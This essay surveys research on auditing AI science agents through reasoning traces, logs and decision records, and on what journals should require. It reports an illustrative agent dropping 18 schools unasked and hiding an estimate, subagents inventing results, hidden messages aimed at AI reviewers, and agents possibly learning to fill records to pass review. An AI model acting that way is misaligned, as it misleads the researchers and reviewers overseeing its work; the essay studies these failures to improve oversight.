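An auditor can misread a record even when it is complete enough to restart a run. In the breakfast trace, the agent writes that schools that left early got little of the programme, and soon afterwards it drops them. Most readers would conclude that the agent dropped the schools for that reason. But it might have been about to drop them anyway, and the wording would be the same in either case.

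### Which step changed the answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can find the important steps in a trace by reading it. To measure a step's real importance, they restarted the model many times from the text just before the step and many times from the text just after it. They then compared how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

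A = Q − V

V is the probability of reaching the original answer from just before the step, and Q is the probability from just after it.

Suppose the department restarts the breakfast agent 50 times before the line about early leavers and 50 times after it. If the agent drops the 18 schools in 20 of the runs restarted before the line and 45 of those restarted after it, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and the line mattered a great deal. If the counts are instead 44 and 45, the advantage is 0.02, and the agent had practically made its decision before it wrote the line.

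Du and colleagues did this for small Qwen3 models, running 50 continuations from each step on maths problems that ranged from school exercises to competition questions. An estimate near 50% from 50 tries is typically off by about 7 percentage points, so simply comparing neighbouring steps would produce many false alarms. They therefore looked for lasting shifts along the trace. They called a step consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points.

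Few steps met this standard, only 1.8% of steps on the main test problems for the smallest model. A step's wording was also a poor guide to whether it met the standard. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

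Four open models with up to 32 billion parameters then judged the importance of every step from the text. Du and colleagues scored how well these judges ranked consequential steps above the rest. Even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score, because 50 continuations only estimate a step's true importance. They therefore calculated a ceiling by checking how well half of the continuations predicted the results of the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling on the main test problems and about a sixth on problems from another benchmark.

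Training the judges on measured examples helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For those solutions, the trained judges' overall ranking score was about half the ceiling. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were consequential, close to the most that the noise allowed. For solutions that ended in the right answer, the share was only 8–16%, against a ceiling of 72%. The difference may be partly because the consequential step in a wrong solution was often the one that stated the answer, which made it easy to identify.

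Sometimes a trace has no decisive step for an auditor to find. Du and colleagues gave one model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint that favoured one verdict. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of traces without the hint but only 15% with it, though the model still wrote out its reasoning.

The judges were much weaker than the best current models, and all the training and scoring used maths. Among untrained judges, larger ones did better, so a leading model might close some of the gap. But after training, a judge's size made little difference, which suggests that the text contains only part of the information.

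Advantage also doesn't show where the errors are. If, in nearly every restart, the breakfast agent writes a script that averages the zeros, that step has an advantage close to zero, even though the result depends on it. An auditor should look for high-advantage steps to learn why the agent chose one analysis over another, but still has to check the routine steps to learn whether the analysis is sound.

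### People reading the same kind of text

People also struggle to see how the parts of a trace depend on each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence at a time from traces by two open models and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. They turned 50 of these cases into multiple-choice questions, each with one influential sentence and three that made no difference.

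In one question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer for the source of that sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started on something else. An earlier sentence restating the problem, including the distance, seems the more obvious source, but the model could do without it, presumably because the original problem also gave the distance.

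Eighty people with university degrees answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Having a scientific or technical background, using AI frequently, and spending more time on a question made no measurable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time, so agreement among readers was weak evidence that they had understood the trace.

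The test is harder than most audits because participants had to identify what made the model write a particular sentence next, while an auditor mainly wants to know what affected the conclusion. The maths was also easy enough that the models may hardly have needed their written reasoning, so each sentence may have depended unusually little on the ones before it. Participants scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on traces from Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Still, an auditor who decides that the 0.6 led to the exclusion of the 18 schools is making the same kind of causal guess from the order and wording of the text.

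### Weaker models as readers

An organisation that cannot afford to have people read every trace may use a cheap model to check an expensive one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weak models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones. From 84,396 traces by 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions, they gave two small models progressively longer opening portions and asked them to finish the problem. A trace scored well if the small models could reach the right answer from many stopping points.

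The strong models' accuracy had a weak negative correlation with this score (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for how much its traces helped. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the most accurate and ranked first and third, so a more capable model's traces are not necessarily harder to follow. Concise traces often helped less, perhaps because they left out steps that a strong model can do without.

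A small model might copy an answer that appears early in the trace. Roytburg and colleagues removed the parts where the answer had already appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The score also helped predict how well weak models could check traces on maths and logic, but it was less useful for traces that relied on facts. This makes sense because a reader can follow a calculation from the text, but has to know or look up whether a stated fact is true. The main scores came only from problems that all the strong models had solved, so they measure how well a weak reader follows sound reasoning, which is easier than noticing a flaw.

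### Finding errors or gaining confidence

A trace could help a reviewer find mistakes, or it could just make the reviewer more confident. Levy and colleagues warn in *State over Tokens* that text resembling careful deliberation can increase trust without justifying it. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, point to automation complacency, a related tendency to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them.

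The sentence-deletion test can't show whether a trace helps reviewers find errors or only reassures them, because it measured neither trust nor the ability to find errors. A reader could fail it and still notice that a trace adds two numbers wrongly. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some reviewers the trace and others only the report, for both sound and flawed runs. If the trace helps, reviewers who have it should be more confident than the others in the sound runs and less confident in the flawed ones, whereas if it only reassures them, they should be more confident in both.

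### A hundred hours with the logs of two projects

The most detailed example of people reading science agents' logs comes from a team led by Princeton University researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes what the team calls shadow evaluations, in which an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and an author of that paper reviews the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

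One agent had to find a way to measure and control the personality traits of language models. The other had to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found major faults from the papers alone. For example, the second agent drew a general negative conclusion from a few failed attempts.

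The logs showed that the first agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The second considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent. The team found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the problem each time.

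Even after over a hundred hours of reading, the co-authors disagreed about the cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had become locked into their early conclusions and could not use feedback. Both explanations fit an agent that responds to a harsh review by adding caveats. An agent that lacks creativity needs better ideas, but one that is stuck might only need to start again without its earlier notes. The team could test these explanations by restarting the second agent at hour 14, giving it a promising new approach in some runs and a blank context in others.

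The researchers acknowledge that they may have noticed failures more readily when those failures fitted their expectations. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. One of their categories is poor resource management, which they applied to the agents for leaving money unspent. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and they counted that as poor management too. Both criticisms may be fair, but a category that covers both underspending and overspending is hard to contradict.

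There is also evidence that the readers did not simply find what they expected. Before the experiment, the team surveyed twelve collaborators. Most predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, and most predicted that an agent would select favourable results, but the log analysis reported neither problem.

Having a model read the logs did not solve the problem. After some pilot runs, the team gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main failures. The AI reviewers that read the agents' drafts raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed the fatal ones among numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

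Few organisations could spare the time to read logs this closely. At 50 hours per paper, the 936 studies in the alphaXiv trial would take 46,800 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work for one person. Many of those runs were probably shorter than six days and would take less time to read, but the total would still far exceed the time journals spend on review.

### Summaries that point to the log

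Reviewers can save time by reading a summary in which every statement links to the lines of the record that support it. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer-care system that links each intermediate step to a named source, so a doctor can check how the system combined its findings without reconstructing its whole line of reasoning.

The links help only if someone opens them. Lotz and Wenzel report that when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations lead to a real source on the right topic that does not support the specific claim. A summary of a log could contain the same kind of error, but it would be easier to check because the cited line is in the same record.

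Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary of the breakfast run that left out the 0.6 could still have a correct link for every statement. The reviewer therefore also needs a list of all the results the harness recorded.

### Giving a judge one narrow question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed piece of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. A language model could therefore read another model's log competently even if it would do the research itself poorly. They are replying to the objection that a model used to check logs would also need checking, and so would its checker, without end.

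They demonstrated this on 50 customer-service tasks from a benchmark that simulates an airline. Language models read the agents' logs and judged whether the benchmark should have marked each agent's result as correct. The researchers then checked each task themselves and found that 25 contained errors or ambiguities, such as an official answer that broke the airline's own policy. When they removed those tasks, the average rate at which agents solved a task on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

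The doubling is not independent evidence that the tasks were faulty. The success rate on the removed tasks works out to only about 1.6%, and removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether those tasks are broken or just hard. The manual check and another team's independent discovery of many of the same problems are stronger evidence.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects practical advice from several organisations that test AI. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining each category in detail, with examples that do and don't fit, and splitting long logs because models can overlook material in the middle. Models used as judges sometimes report things that aren't in the log, so they should cite the lines they rely on. People should then label a sample of logs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample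 should include logs in which the judge found nothing, to show how much it missed. Dubois and colleagues present these as current best practices and call for more systematic research into which of them work.

For the breakfast run, a useful question would be, "Did the agent obtain an estimate of the programme's effect that is missing from the report?" A judge could answer by citing the line with the 0.6. Asking "Is this analysis biased?" could lead the judge to make up a story about motives. Luo and colleagues' judge, which benefited greatly from logs and code, also checked for one defined flaw at a time. But a precise question can still mislead a judge, as the outdated answer key misled Zhang and Li's judges.

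Narrow questions also miss problems nobody thought to ask about. A judge looking for missing estimates would not report the averaged zeros. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category for cases that don't fit the definitions, and reading some logs by hand before writing any questions. In their example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a security test, and reading the logs by hand showed that some had refused to carry out key steps. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, because the models phrased them in different ways.

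### How many logs to sample

Reading a random sample helps an auditor find problems that no question anticipated, and estimate how common they are. If a problem affects a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen logs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in 5% of runs, a sample of 20 logs has a 64% chance of including it, and a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance. If the problem occurs in 1% of runs, reaching 95% takes 299 logs. Dubois and colleagues therefore also recommend choosing some logs because they look suspicious, such as those from successful runs that finished unusually quickly. These logs may reveal rare problems sooner, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how common a problem is without allowing for how they were chosen.

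Random sampling is less useful within a single trace. In Du and colleagues' test of the smallest model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. At that rate, a random sample of 20 steps has about a 30% chance of including at least one consequential step.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the problem whenever it appears in a log. If they notice it only half the time, a problem that occurs in 5% of runs is as hard to find as one that occurs in 2.5%, and the number of logs needed for a 95% chance of finding it rises from 59 to 119.

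## What records should journals and laboratories require?

Reviewers can only sample logs that authors have kept and are willing to share, and most journals ask for much less. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, most of which only require authors to disclose that they used AI. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal now require every published paper to include a statement listing the AI tools used and the tasks they performed (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*).

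The education department could comply with one true sentence saying that an AI agent had analysed the attendance data, but readers would learn nothing from it about the 18 schools.

### What some journals and conferences add

*Science* tells authors to include the full prompt in the methods section, along with the tool and its version. This rule is clear for a chatbot that answers one question, but an agent's harness sends the model a new prompt at every turn, usually including earlier results. Read literally, the rule would cover the prompt that contained the 0.6, but most authors would probably submit only the question they had typed. *Science* also requires authors to share their data and code, and *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the journal has worked with a company called DataSeer to check whether they do.

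The publisher Frontiers recommends more than it requires. Its guidance, *Stay traceable*, advises researchers to log their prompts, model versions and dates, and to be ready to share the log. It also includes a prompt for having the AI write the log entry at the end of a session, though that entry would be the model's account of the session rather than a log captured by software.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, required authors to disclose how much of the work AI had done. The conference's *Paper Submissions* page grades AI involvement in four stages of each project, from A (more than 95% human) to D (more than 95% AI), and lists the results of agents' audits of the submitted code.

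None of these rules requires authors to submit an agent's full log. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that disclosure of AI use in bioRxiv preprints did not reliably indicate that authors also shared their code or data, even when they named the tool and explained its purpose.

### A shared standard, still in draft

The World Conferences on Research Integrity are consulting researchers and publishers on a common standard for disclosure in research articles. The second of three rounds ran from July to October 2026. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues report that the organisers will refine a draft called the "Vancouver Standard" in the third round, planned for late 2026 to early 2027. They also cite a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their use of AI when publishing.

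For the second round, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, proposed that authors disclose any use of AI that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement". They suggested 18 categories of task, from generating ideas to editing text. The breakfast run would clearly meet this threshold, and the department would tick categories such as data cleaning and quantitative analysis. A reviewer would know which stages to examine, but not what the agent decided at any of them.

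The consultation did not settle whether authors should have to keep logs or who should be able to see them. One option was to treat logging as good practice but open the records only for investigations. Some participants wanted authors to describe how they had checked the AI's work, while others thought this would be too much of a burden.

### Submitting the whole log

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the complete log and code with every paper that an AI scientist system generates, because their judge caught far more flaws when it had both. A reviewer of the breakfast paper could use them to find the 0.6, the script that averaged the zeros and the codebook the agent had opened. Luo and colleagues caution that their methods may miss flaws that leave no sign in the log.

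An agent's log may also leave out what people did. A researcher who corrects a script by hand changes the result without producing a tool call. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) therefore proposes a "supervision log" that records every file change and its time, whether a person or the agent made it. On the paper's six-level scale, the PROOF Ladder, other people can reproduce the results at level 3, and level 4 adds the supervision log and a full transcript of the prompts. At the top level, independent researchers regenerate the analysis and sign cryptographic statements to confirm it.

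The scale measures how well researchers monitored the AI, and Barnes states that it does not measure whether their results are accurate. The breakfast analysis could reach the top level with all three errors intact if everyone who regenerated it followed the same plan. Barnes also hopes that matching the transcript against the file history will help determine agents' motivations, but the experiments on stated reasons suggest that it will often reveal only the motivations the agents wrote down.

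### A short record of decisions

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that researchers should keep a shorter record during the work so that others can check the choices AI shaped. Journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and those choices now include what to study. The timing matters because, as Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out, researchers may not be able to reconstruct afterwards exactly how they used AI.

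Muellerklein's *TRACE* describes software that runs beside an AI tool and logs who proposed each approach, whether anyone had asked for it, and whether the researcher accepted, revised or rejected it. Muellerklein also reviewed 547 environmental-science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it suggested or what the researchers did with its suggestions.

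In five Berkeley projects that used the software, people and AI proposed decisions about equally often, and people corrected or overrode more than 12% of the AI's work. Muellerklein presents this rate as a measure of the AI's reliability, but it also depends on how carefully people checked, and it would be zero for a researcher who accepted everything.

For the breakfast run, the same fields plus a column for the effect on the result would give this record:

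| Choice | Proposed by | Requested? | Response from the department | Estimate under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 18 schools that left early | Agent | No | None | 0.6 |
| Compare schools that joined with schools that did not, instead of comparing before with after | Agent | No | None | Not run |

A reviewer could read this record in a minute and would see that the exclusion tripled the estimate and that nobody had approved it. The record would probably have no row for the averaged zeros, because the agent did not treat averaging them as a choice.

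Software can check such a record against the code. *DADR* (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a file format in which people record their decisions before or during an analysis, which they can carry out with any tools. An automatic check then assesses whether the code follows those decisions. If the department had recorded that the analysis should cover all 240 schools, the check could have flagged the script that dropped 18 of them.

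### The case for asking less

Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish in English, argues that publishers already ask for too much. In *Back to Basics*, a February 2026 essay in The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman writes that vague and demanding rules lead authors to hide their AI use for fear that reviewers will mark them down, and that editors have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate prompt logs. Staiman wants publishers to ask instead whether the data are reliable and whether others can reproduce the results, and to hold authors responsible for the answers.

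Good evidence shows that authors hide their use of AI, but there is less evidence that heavy reporting requirements are the cause. He and Bu found that journals' policies had not curbed the rise of AI-assisted writing, but most of those policies require only disclosure, which takes an author a sentence or two. Stigma is a better supported explanation. Weaver and colleagues cite studies in which disclosing AI use reduced readers' trust. If stigma is the main problem, a longer form would worsen it only by making AI use look more suspicious.

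Staiman wants stricter rules for some uses of AI than for others. A table in the essay calls for close scrutiny of AI used in data cleaning, statistical analysis and code, which is most of what the breakfast agent did. It requires no declaration for generating research questions, on the grounds that ideas do not affect reproducibility, and makes declaration optional for interpreting results. Trattner disagrees about research questions and has the stronger argument for science agents, because an analysis can be reproducible and still answer the wrong question, as the breakfast run does.

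Staiman also wants authors to confirm that AI tools "did not replace my judgment in analytical decisions". Nobody in the department could honestly sign that, because nobody there knew about the exclusion. People can't take responsibility for an agent's choices without knowing what they were. *TRACE* (2026), a separate proposal that shares its name with Muellerklein's software, makes this part of the workflow by showing the agent's consequential choices beside its work. A researcher then accepts, returns or refuses the work in their own words. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, adds that a documented record supports due process if outsiders later have to investigate. A short record therefore serves Staiman's aim of accountability better than a signature alone.

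### Length against use

A journal that received full logs would have to find someone to read them. At the Princeton-led team's pace of roughly 50 hours per project, reading the logs of 500 submissions a year would take 25,000 hours. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes for each submission's decision record, all 500 would take about 167 hours.

Language models could do much of the reading, but some journals prohibit reviewers from using them. JCI does, partly because a reviewer who uploads a manuscript may be sharing confidential material with an AI company. A journal with such a rule would have to run the checks itself, on a system it controls.

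*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for the life sciences, calls comprehensive logging "neither practical nor necessary". It asks researchers to record which models they used, for what purpose, how they verified the outputs and what human judgement they applied. It makes an exception for prompts that systematically shape the results, and says researchers should document those prompts like any other method. The exception largely covers autonomous agents, because their instructions and choices are the method.

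In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urges mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The essay's own disclosure lists each use of a chatbot, down to recalling a forgotten word. This takes one paragraph for an essay that a person wrote, but an equally detailed account of an agent's run with thousands of tool calls would be a log.

### Confidential data and unpublished ideas

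A full log contains everything the agent read, which may include patients' records or a colleague's unpublished idea. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose packaging logs, prompts and settings with a one-page summary called an inspection card. In their demonstration, they removed the confidential transcripts and published hashes of them instead. In a dispute, an investigator could obtain a transcript and use its hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since publication, but a reviewer with only the hash could not learn what the transcript contains.

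Hospitals and statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse sensitive data inside secure systems, and a journal could give an auditor access to a log in the same way. This is slower than downloading a file, so it suits investigations better than routine review.

Secrecy can also harm researchers. Jackson and colleagues describe two recent disputes in which scientists questioned whether their exchanges with an AI tool had contributed to discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced. Both companies deny it. A researcher with a sealed, dated log could at least show which ideas they gave the tool and when.

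### Reasoning that the provider withholds

Most closed models do not expose their raw reasoning traces, so authors who used them could not comply if a journal required the traces. Barnes prefers open-weight models because they are more transparent, but a journal that insisted on them would exclude many otherwise sound papers.

A more workable rule would cover what the author's harness can capture: the instructions, every tool call and result, the files, and all the text the provider returned. Authors would label any reasoning text as raw or summarised. Losing any raw reasoning the provider withholds would matter less than it might seem, since a trace is probably least reliable about short decisions such as which schools to include, and the log would still contain both estimates.

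### Records written for the grader

If a record affects whether a journal accepts a paper, authors have a reason to make it look good. Luo and colleagues cite a report that researchers have hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers, and warn that AI scientist systems could learn to manipulate review too. Even without hidden messages, an agent trained on which papers passed review might learn to fill its record with sensible objections and modest doubts, regardless of what determined its choices.

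Journals can reduce this pressure by not scoring the quality of the reasoning. Reviewers can use a stated reason to decide what to investigate, but they should give credit only for things that software or another person can check, such as whether the record lists every estimate in the log. An agent can still game that check, but the easiest way to pass it is to list the estimates honestly.

### Comparing the three kinds of record

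A rerunnable package contains the original data, the code and the software versions. It must include the original data because nobody could restore the 18 missing schools if the department supplied only `sample_222.csv`. To rerun the agent itself, a reviewer also needs the instructions, the harness and access to the same model, which a provider may withdraw.

| | Full log | Short decision record | Rerunnable package |
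|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Cheap to capture, but can take days to read | Some effort throughout the project, minutes to read | Effort to prepare, then computing time and an expert to choose the tests |
| Execution errors | Good, if someone compares the code with the data's documentation | Poor, since people rarely record a mistake as a choice | Best, because a reviewer can run and correct the code |
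| Framing errors | Good for alternatives that the agent ran and dropped | Good for choices that someone recognised as choices | Good for alternatives that a reviewer thinks of |
| Interpretation errors | Limited: the evidence is there, but nothing points to it | Useful if the record has to justify the main claim | Useful if a reviewer can change the data and rerun the agent |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared the three records on the same set of flawed papers. They suggest that a journal should require the package and the short record with every paper in which an agent made analytic choices. The short record would be much more useful if it also included a list of every estimate of the main effect, which the harness can generate without relying on the agent, and a sentence on what in the study's design justifies the wording of the conclusion. To write that sentence,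 the department would have had to explain why "raised" was justified when head teachers had chosen whether to join.

Laboratories should keep the full log and deposit its final hash with the journal at submission, so that they cannot edit the log later without detection. The journal could then check a random tenth of the logs, plus any in dispute. A laboratory that submitted 20 papers a year would have about an 88% chance of at least one random check that year (1 − 0.9²⁰). At 50 hours per log, checking a tenth of 500 submissions would take 2,500 hours, so the checks would have to be narrow. The most useful check would look for estimates that appear in the log but are missing from the short record.
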